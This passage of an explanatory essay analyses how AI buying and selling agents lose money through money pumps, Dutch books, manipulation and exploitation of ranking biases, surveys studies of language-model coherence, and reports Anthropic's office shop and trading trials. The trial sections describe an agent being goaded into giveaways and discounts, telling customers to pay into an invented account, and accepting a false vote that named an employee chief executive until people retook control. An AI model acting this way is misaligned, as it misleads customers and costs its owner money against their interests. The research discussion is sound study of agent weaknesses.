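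2. Replace the opponent with one that ignores the agent's habits. If the loss disappears, the cause was strategic exploitation.
3. Put all the possible end results on one menu, instead of making offers one after another. If the loss disappears, the cause was a money pump.

The shopping agent's three $9 losses give different results:

| How the agent lost $9 | Information corrected | Opponent replaced | One menu |
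|---|---|---|---|
| Three swaps at $3 each | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Seller waited for the third offer | $9 | $0 | $9 |
| Seller lied that the cheaper monitor was discontinued | $0 | $9 | $9 |

The swaps involved no false claims, and the agent would lose money even without a cunning dealer. If a dealer offers swaps at random, the agent accepts half of them on average, so after about six offers it has its old monitor back and is $9 poorer. If the agent instead chose from a single menu, it could keep monitor A for free, or have B for $3, C for $6, or A for $9. Its circular ranking doesn't settle which it would take, because for each option there is another it prefers. But only paying $9 for A is a sure loss, and on this menu the agent could keep A for free instead.

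The haggling agent pays $200 to a seller who asks every customer for $206, then $203, then $200. The lie works just as well when the seller tells it to everyone, and it led to only one purchase, so there is no sequence of purchases to remove.

For a Dutch book, the menu shows the combined result of the bets. An agent that sells a rain ticket for 30 cents and a no-rain ticket for 60 would refuse the same two sales as a package labelled "lose 10 cents whatever the weather".

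Correcting the agent's information has to mean undoing what someone else did to it, rather than telling the agent everything. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) describes Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but can't see the result. She will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed heads. A bookmaker who offers her the ticket only when the coin landed tails wins every bet. Showing Betty the coin would prevent her losses, even though nobody misled her.

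Betty isn't incoherent either. On the usual view, coherence depends only on an agent's own probabilities, so we should hold those fixed and vary the rest of the world. If the coin had landed heads, the same ticket would have won. Mahtani proposes a stricter test, in which bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose no matter what the non-logical words in them meant. Under this test, people who are merely unsure of their own beliefs don't count as incoherent.

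A loss can also have several causes. A forger might write a fake review because it has noticed that this agent trusts reviews. Correcting the review removes the loss, and so does replacing the forger with someone who hasn't studied the agent. But if a lie and a predictable haggling rule would each have cost the office the same $9, removing only one of them changes nothing, so it is worth trying the changes in pairs before ruling out every cause.

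Operators can often rerun an AI agent from a saved state. The agent's answers may vary between runs, so operators should compare averages over many replays.

### Losses that survive every replay

If none of these changes removes the loss, the agent may have made an error, such as leaving out a delivery charge, or it may have known less than the other party, as Betty did.

The agent's objective may also differ from its principal's. The agent that paid $9 for Saturday delivery to a closed office might not have known the opening hours, or it might want fast delivery for its own sake. The office can find out which by telling the agent the hours and letting it choose again. An agent that shares the office's aim will now save the $9, while one that just wants speed will spend it again.

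The kinds of loss may be hard to tell apart if the agent serves a commercial interest through the questions it asks its user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this practice. For example, an agent that asks about screen size but never about budget might steer people to expensive monitors without making a false claim or disobeying a request.

The same paper warns against treating every changed choice as a loss. In the e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the promoting chatbot made people much more likely to choose sponsored books, but the researchers found no significant drop in how many people kept their book when offered $1 instead. Before looking for a cause, one should check whether the principal ended up worse off.

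### When the top of the list is for sale

Platforms and sellers can learn to profit from an agent's habits without saying anything false. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and a buying agent. The agent, a fixed formula rather than a live language model, scored products on quality and price but added bonuses for badges, persuasive wording and a high place in the list. The bonus for first place was far larger than any difference in quality and price.

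Sellers chose how much to bid for prominence and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. The platform chose how much bids counted in its ranking, and also controlled badges and decoy products. Platform and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso measured the buyer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Platform | Sellers | Buyer's average gain | Change |
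|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by quality | Don't bid or embellish | 0.303 | |
| Learns | Don't bid or embellish | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Ranks by quality | Learn | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Learns | Learn | 0.191 | −37.1% |

These conditions work much like the replays. When the platform ranked by quality regardless of what it could earn from the agent's bias, the loss disappeared. Buyers did slightly better than with passive sellers, which Affonso attributes to better sellers having more to spend on promotion. In another run, list position was the agent's only bias and wording had no effect on its choices, yet the buyer still lost 29.4%, so most of the harm is strategic exploitation.

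The 27% is harder to interpret, but it probably reflects the loss caused by a ranking unrelated to quality. The platform earned its money from winning bids, so when nobody bid it had no profit to learn from.

An agent that always takes the first product listed can lose value even when nobody is exploiting it. In Affonso's market, the best product is worth 0.41 more than its price and the worst is worth 0.12 less. The agent gains 0.41 if the platform sorts by quality and about 0.14 on average if the platform shuffles the list, but it loses 0.12 if the worst seller has bought the top place. In the last case, it is 0.53 worse off than if it had chosen the best product. Shuffling the list would recover 0.26 of this, which is the part due to exploitation, and the other 0.27 is due to the agent's own error.

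If the platform labels the list "best first" while selling the top place, it is also making a false claim. An agent that relies on the label has been manipulated. Correcting the label would help that agent, but not one that takes the first product out of habit.

Live models vary widely in how much they favour the product in first position. Buecheler and colleagues found that this preference offset at most 3.2% of a product's price for price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for two small models that were barely sensitive to price. Affonso's buyer is more like the small models, so the simulated losses do not predict how much stronger models would lose.

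### When wording creates a cycle

A dealer can also create a cycle by changing how it describes a product. Suppose an agent prefers monitor A to monitor B when it reads that nine in ten buyers keep A, but prefers B when it reads that one in ten returns A. The office owns A. The dealer mentions the returns, and the agent pays $3 to swap A for B. Then the dealer mentions the buyers who keep A, and the agent pays $3 to swap back. The office has spent $6 and ends up with the monitor it started with.

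Suppose a dealer uses manipulation to build a money pump, changing the description of the goods between trades. Offering all the outcomes on one menu would stop the loss, as with any money pump. Using the same description throughout would also stop it, because the agent's preferences are not circular under either description alone. Neutral wording would make no difference to an agent that ranks three monitors in a circle. So it makes sense to correct the information first, and to attribute the loss to the agent's ranking only if the loss remains.

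Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is irrational. Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) replies that these valuations are better understood as preferences that hold other things being equal. It adds that standard decision theory can accommodate descriptions if they are part of what the agent chooses. On that view, the agent may have got something it valued for its $6, a monitor with a better description, but the office did not.

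Rewording a problem can change language models' choices a great deal. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. We can't infer from a single pair of wordings how often ordinary rewording would reverse a choice.

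Even the order of two options can change which one a model chooses. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, with the models' reasoning switched off. They compared 30 sets of choices with the choices made when the two options were swapped. In 8 sets, by one of the paper's tests, the swap changed whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking. In 26, it changed the ranking or where the choices broke it.

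A model's pooled answers can also contain a cycle that appears in no single conversation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent, and that combining them can produce a cycle, just as majority voting can. Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can also hide inconsistency. Anyone who suspects a money pump should therefore look for the cycle within one session and under one wording.

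### Coherent players, incoherent group

An office can lose money to a preference cycle that exists only across sessions of its shopping agent. Suppose a new session handles each of the dealer's offers. One session prefers B to A, the next prefers C to B, and the last prefers A to C. Each session may have a consistent ranking, but the office still pays $9. Forecasters with different beliefs can have a combined loss in the same way. If one trades rain tickets at 30 cents and another at 60, a bettor can buy from the first, sell to the second and keep 30 cents whether or not it rains.

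Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, worked out when an outside observer can make a sure profit like this from the players of a game. They start from the idea that a player's choice reveals a preference. If a player chooses rock over paper, it should accept a bet that pays it the difference between what rock earns and what paper would have earned. In general, a player i that chooses strategy j over strategy k should accept a bet, in force only if it plays j, that pays it

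uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ)

where s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' moves. The observer chooses which of these bets to make with each player, and for how much. An outcome of the game is "jointly coherent" if no set of bets gives the observer a profit at that outcome without risking a loss at any other.

Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of moves at random from a known distribution and tells each player only its own move. No player can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light does roughly this for two drivers at a crossing.

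One half of the proof shows that if a correlated equilibrium can produce an outcome, no set of bets lets the observer profit there without ever losing elsewhere. In the equilibrium, obeying is at least as good as switching, so every bet the observer can make pays the player at least zero on average. The observer therefore can't gain on average, but would if they never lost and profited at an outcome with positive probability. The other half uses linear duality, as de Finetti's theorem does.

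In one of the paper's examples, two players can each have a sensible reason for their move and still lose money as a pair. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player may choose Top because it expects Right, and the column player may choose Left because it expects Top. Each choice is the best reply to some belief, so neither player is incoherent on its own. Suppose the observer bets at unit stakes on every alternative to Top, Bottom, Left and Right. If the players choose Top and Left, the row player gets 0 when it could have had 5 or 7, so it pays the observer 5 + 7 = 12. The column player gets 7 when it could have had 5 or 0, so the observer pays it 2 + 7 = 9 and keeps 3. The observer makes 3 whenever both players avoid the middle options, 1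 when only one does, and nothing at Middle and Centre, the only jointly coherent outcome.

The theorem connects coherence to game theory by showing that players who avoid sure losses as a group must play as if guided by an equilibrium. It parallels de Finetti's result that a bettor who avoids sure losses must bet as if guided by a probability distribution.

But this doesn't protect the players from each other. In rock-paper-scissors, it is a correlated equilibrium for both players to choose each move with equal probability, independently of each other, which gives each of the nine outcomes a probability of one in nine. Rock against paper is therefore jointly coherent. An observer who bets that the rock player should have chosen paper wins 1 if the opponent plays rock or paper, but loses 2 if the opponent plays scissors, and no combination of bets removes the risk. The rock player still loses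 1 to the other player, but the pair as a whole loses nothing.

The theorem also does not limit how often an outcome occurs. In a match of a hundred rounds between two players who choose at random, one could play rock every time and the other paper. This is extremely unlikely but possible, so it too is jointly coherent.

The test becomes stricter if the players must also state how likely they think each other's moves are. In rock-paper-scissors, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to choose independently, giving each move equal probability, so a player that chooses rock and gives its opponent an 80% chance of playing scissors exposes the pair to a sure loss. That player's probabilities are coherent on their own, but they don't fit the other player's incentives, so it can't detect the problem by checking its own beliefs for consistency.

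## How consistent are the preferences and beliefs of current language models?

Researchers can look for Dutch books against a language model without betting any money. They ask the model for the probabilities of several related events, treat the answers as prices, and have a computer search for the most profitable set of bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this method to stock market forecasts from fifteen models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

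Each model saw a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days, without the company's name, and had to forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar split the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a small move in either direction". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, with no record of its other answers. The test covered 100 combinations of stock and date, all from late 2025.

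The search for the best bets is a linear program. With pᵢ for the model's stated probability of event i, eᵢ for the outcome (1 or 0) and bᵢ for the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys (negative for tickets sold), the arbitrage profit is

max over b of (min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The bettor chooses the bets that maximize its worst-case profit, which the limit on tickets lets us express per dollar staked. By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the model's answers are coherent.

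In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000 and a small rise 0.3833, but gave "one or the other" 0.8167. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the combination. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way the bettor keeps the difference in price:

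(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

The same number measures how far the answers are from coherent. Raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the combination by 0.011 makes them add up, and no smaller set of corrections would work.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So on average, making the Mistral model's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. None of the newer Claude, GPT or Gemini models in the test was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

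Nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits are hypothetical and serve as a measure of incoherence. An agent that did trade could protect itself by buying only at prices below its stated probabilities and selling only at prices above them. A margin of 1 cent each way would have protected GPT-OSS-120B on about 94 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed about 20 cents on average, and few people would want to trade at those prices.

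### A phone battery at 70%

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes a model more or less coherent. In one experiment, they added notes from the user that should not have affected the forecast, and some raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and from one in which the user felt optimistic about the stock. Notes that mentioned a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also raised the profit.

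The numbers may have this effect because they pull every answer in the same direction. If a model's answers all drift toward 70%, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%. Someone who can insert a number into the prompt could then create a Dutch book against a model that had been nearly coherent.

Useful information in the prompt sometimes increased the profit too. A news headline about the company raised it, and a recommended forecasting procedure raised it sharply. A list of how often past returns had landed in each range lowered it. Forecasts that linked two stocks, or several days, were less coherent than forecasts for one stock on one day.

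Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. Averaging the answers from five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in every run. So GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent probabilities when related questions are in the same prompt, and random variation is not the main reason its answers are incoherent when the questions are asked separately.

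### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models are incoherent because of how they choose words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then either writes the most probable one or draws one at random. He argues that neither method can reliably produce coherent bets.

Suppose that events A and B can't both happen, and that a model is torn between three sets of answers about how likely they are:

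| Weight the model gives this set | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. If the model always writes its most probable answer, it will give the top row's 30% for A and 40% for B. But it will give 30% for "A or B", because the other two rows both have that number and their combined weight is 0.6. If the tickets pay $100, the model will buy one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person unsure which of the three rows to believe could take their weighted average, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and their sum, 46%, for "A or B".

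Preferences can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A-B-C, and 0.2 each to B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. Then it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6. If it always gives the more probable answer, its choices form a cycle, as majority votes can when voters rank the options differently. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model may then contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

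Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's word probabilities for related questions all come from the same weighted set of views, as they do in the table. It also assumes that the model spreads its probability widely across different answers. If the top row had a weight of more than 0.5, its answer to each question would always be the most probable, so a model that always wrote its most probable answer would be coherent. Goldstein expects models to keep spreading their probability, because their training text is varied and their training penalizes extreme predictions.

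The results for GPT-OSS-120B count against the second assumption. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so it is seldom split between answers. It was still incoherent, so Goldstein's conclusion holds for this model, but probably for another reason. We also can't tell from the argument how large the losses will be. The model in the table loses $40 on three $100 tickets, about 13 cents per dollar staked, while GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar.

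Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a narrower result that doesn't depend on how the model picks its words. Suppose two people each wrote half of a model's training text, and one always asserts a claim that the other always denies. The first writes formally 60% of the time and casually 40%, and the second does the reverse. A perfect next-word predictor will use a question's style to guess which writer it is imitating, so it will affirm the claim with probability 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is casual. If the model trades at those probabilities a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, a bettor can ask casually and buy the ticket for 40 cents, then ask formally and sell it back for 60, keeping 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

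A perfect text predictor can change its answer about a claim when the user's style changes, because style in its training text is evidence of what an author will say, even though the user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More data or a bigger model wouldn't fix this, since the predictor is already perfect. The proof applies to models trained purely to predict text, and further training can reward a model for giving the same answer in both styles.

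Dragonevskiy's own measurements fit this account. Small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same. Changing the format or negating the question allowed guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers and can make the next one consistent with them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with forecasting questions about politics, business and other public events. It checked whether a model gave equivalent descriptions of an event the same probability, whether its probabilities for a full set of alternatives added up to one, and whether it ever rated a broader event less likely than a narrower one. Each check used ten scenarios.

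When each question had its own chat, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Qwen 2.5, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, also improved. Thirty scenarios are too few to show that a model is always coherent within a conversation, but the results agree with GPT-OSS-120B's results when it saw all 14 events at once. Goldstein's "never" therefore describes separate conversations much better than single ones.

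### Do models' preferences run in circles?

Early tests found that models' preferences were very consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at various prices. Economists can check such choices for contradictions. For example, suppose an office agent has $10 a week for coffee and tea. In the first week, coffee costs $2 a bag and tea $1, and the agent buys four coffees and two teas. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and it buys two coffees and four teas. Each basket would have cost $8 in the week when the agent chose the other. The agent therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, which is inconsistent with any utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

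Consistency is usually scored by shrinking all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The score is the fraction of the budgets that remains. The office agent scores 0.8, because with less than $8 it could not have afforded the basket it passed up. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in each of four areas (risk, time, social preferences and food), which is higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

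Other studies also reported high consistency. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, though some had goals that people would find unappealing. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that their choices were generally transitive. The only violations came from versions tuned for chat or following instructions, which are the versions people mostly use.

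Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models from several families satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, whatever their size or family. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as economic agents. With reasoning on, the small open-weight model Qwen3 chose between gambles almost exactly by their expected monetary value.

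But Qwen3 also strongly preferred a gamble with known 50-50 odds to one with unknown odds. If it does so whichever side wins, it has the preferences that Elga and Gustafsson's dealer exploits with tickets on a coin and an urn. A model can do well on the four axioms and still be exploitable in this way, because the axioms apply only to gambles with known probabilities.

A prompt could also change Qwen3's choices without making them much less coherent. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was clearly better on average. Such prompts lowered its score on the axioms only slightly.

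Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. No model preferred a portfolio that was worse on both counts. On an index where 1 means no preference cycles, four models scored 1 and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. All twelve disliked risk, but to different degrees, so an investor who doesn't state a preference will get a different portfolio depending on the model.

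How the options were presented still affected these models' choices. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. This costs the investor nothing, but when a model rates two different portfolios almost equally, the same bias can determine which one it picks. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two, but seldom which one they preferred.

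Wasson and colleagues found much less orderly choices in the five models they tested. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, two at a time, making 21 pairs. The researchers used scenarios at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer instead of asking each question many times.

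In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers all fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 0.9 in only 8 of those sets. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first condition in 10 of its 12 sets and both conditions in 6.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the models might be drawing at random from several consistent rankings, as in Goldstein's example of a preference cycle. Only 13 of the 60 sets fit this explanation. No mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices in the other 47. This counts against Goldstein's first assumption, at least for moral choices that a model makes without reasoning.

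### Why the tests disagree

Inconsistent choices are easier to detect in a test with more options. Someone who chooses between each pair of three options by tossing a coin will produce a consistent ranking 75% of the time. With seven options, there are 2²¹ possible patterns of choice and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so the chance falls to about 0.24%. By that standard, the five models' 60% on moral choices is far better than random. But reversing a single choice is usually enough to make a consistent set of choices inconsistent. If an agent has a perfect ranking of seven options, reversing its choice on one pair creates a cycle for 15 of the 21 pairs, those whose options are not next to each other in the ranking.

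Tests of belief work the same way. Adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new events. Chen and colleagues used relatively few budgets and only two goods, and with two goods, choices can't form a longer cycle unless some pair of them already conflicts. Andrews thinks richer tests might reveal more inconsistency, and points out that they are easy to run on language models, which can answer thousands of questions.

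However, no test can be complete. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large collection of logically related beliefs for full coherence belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. The agent faces the same difficulty as the tester, so a realistic system can be coherent only up to some level of complexity.

Pooling answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged the results before testing for cycles, which removes the effect of position. This is sensible for measuring how a model values return and risk, but a deployed agent sees its options in only one order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pooled choices fitted a mixture of rankings, even though none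 of its 12 separate sets did.

Consistency probably also depends on what the model is choosing between. A model can compare two portfolios by trading off two numbers, and nearly any fixed rule for this will give consistent results. But it has no such numbers for comparing disloyalty with unfairness. A shopping agent's decisions may resemble the portfolio test when products differ only in price and speed, and the moral test when it has to choose between a monitor and a chair.

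### One agent or many?

Most of the inconsistency in beliefs appears when we compare answers from separate sessions. Whether this makes the model an incoherent agent depends partly on what we count as the agent. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be consistent across all its conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists for a single conversation. He compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser because it sticks to its earlier answers. Sticking to them may help it avoid losses even if it has no other coherent preferences.

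Andrews doubts that a model has to be consistent across different roles, and recommends testing its consistency within a single role. This is reasonable, because a user who asks a model to argue as a cautious adviser may want a different probability for the same event than a user who asks it to argue as an optimist. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends the flexible methods that social scientists developed to interpret unfamiliar cultures, and argues that some of a model's behaviour is better explained in terms other than rationality.

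When two sessions of a model price the same ticket differently, whether anyone takes a sure loss depends on whom the sessions trade for. If both trade for one firm, that firm bears the sure loss. If they trade for different firms, a bettor can still profit from the gap, but neither firm has accepted a sure loss. Each has made a bet that was fair by its own agent's estimate, as people with different opinions do when they trade with each other.

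An office that runs many sessions on one account therefore has a reason to make them consistent, whether or not they count as one agent. It could give each session a record of the prices and trades that earlier sessions agreed to. Consistency improves within single chats, which suggests that this would help, though a long record of trades would be harder to use than a few earlier answers.

### Has anyone made money from a cycle?

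Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps from the inconsistent answers of language models. Andrews cites their work as evidence that people can exploit such answers directly. These money pumps and Dutch books show that a trader could take money from an agent that acted on those answers, but not that any trader has. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's preference cycle to drain wealth from its principal. None of the studies above reports an outsider who profited from a model's preference cycle in real trade.

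These results suggest why such a pump would be hard to run. The trader has to find a cycle among goods the agent is actually buying, and cycles were rare when the options were easy to compare. The agent must also be willing to pay at every step. If the cycle exists only because the model is nearly indifferent and its choices depend on the order of the options, it will pay very little for each exchange. An agent that can see its previous trades may also notice that it is about to buy back what it just gave up.

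Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps against a hostile AI system, repeating the offers until the system had few resources left. The same obstacles would apply, and a system that kept a record of its trades could escape. Goldstein recognizes this and suggests that short conversations might therefore be safer.

An ordinary seller can exploit a model's preference for the first product in a list with a single sale, which makes this preference easier to exploit than cyclic preferences.

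## Which losses have AI agents suffered in real use?

In one of the best-documented cases of an AI agent losing its owner's money, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over the office chat service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase but seldom did by the end of its second, and that staff could still trick the agent.

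The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It bought them after an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too. According to Anthropic, Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so a customer could have got the same bargain without trying to trick it. Mischievous staff also goaded it into some of the sales.

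Claudius made several other mistakes entirely on its own. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

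Staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other people used those to get their own prices reduced afterwards. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. This is manipulation by persuasion, because pleading for a discount adds no facts about what an item is worth. It probably became strategic exploitation as well, since people in the office had a reason to press Claudius for discounts once they knew it gave in.

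Arguing with Claudius about its discounts had little lasting effect. An employee questioned why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Such reversals could become a money pump if someone charged Claudius for each change of policy, but nobody did.

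### What helped the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5), rewrote the instructions and added tools. It found that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

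A new inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder for Claudius to sell at a loss by accident. New payment links let Claudius collect the money before placing an order. Once a customer has paid, the agent does not need to judge whether they are honest, so this protection works even if the agent is gullible.

Giving Claudius a manager helped much less. Anthropic put an AI agent called Seymour Cash in charge of setting sales targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite its manager.

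Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic blames this for their shared blind spots. A plea that persuades one copy of a model is likely to persuade another. An office that wants a check on its agent's purchases would do better to use a fixed rule, a different model or a person.

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them together and kept adjusting the set-up. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer attempts.

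### Onions, votes and reporters

Staff who had tired of asking for discounts tried other tricks. A product engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of a supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The engineer would buy the onions in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay it. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60.

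The price was a fair guess, so the contract did not guarantee the shop a loss. But the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind, and neither agent noticed. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them about the law. The agents made this error themselves by overlooking a fact that anyone could look up, and nobody had lied to them. The shop lost no money because a person stepped in.

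A vote on the manager's name is a clearer case of manipulation. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then suggested "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business. The people running the experiment had to take back control. No money changed hands, but a person in the manager's post could approve their own refunds.

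Anthropic later gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters control of both versions of the shop, and they found creative ways to get things for free. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* puts the losses at more than $1,000 and attributes them to the reporters' social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring someone into doing what they shouldn't. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the figure may not be exact.

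### Whose loss is a free tungsten cube?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful. It says they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." If so, some of the giveaways were losses to the owner but not to the agent. If Claudius cares more about pleasing a customer than about the shop's margin, it prefers giving the cube away to selling it, and would do so again knowing the full cost. Like the shopping agent that pays for Saturday delivery because it likes speed, it can be coherent while its principal loses money.

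The second phase was a rough test of whether the agents lacked the facts or had different aims. The shop mostly stopped having losing weeks after Claudius could see what it had paid for its stock, which suggests that ignorance explains some of the early losses. But Seymour Cash had a tool for setting goals such as making no sales at a loss and still approved most requests for leniency, which helpfulness explains better than ignorance.

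Most of the shop's customers worked for its owner, and many were trying to break it for fun, with nothing to lose if a trick failed. Ordinary customers might try tricks less often, but professional thieves would try harder.

### Haggling losses that nobody noticed

Anthropic also ran a market in which its employees' agents traded with each other. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office chat service, and could not consult their owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

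That was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran in parallel. In the real one and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare what the same object sold for when different models handled the sale.

An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These differences are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. If the two models had bargained equally well, gaps at least this large would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. The estimates could be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as haggled better.

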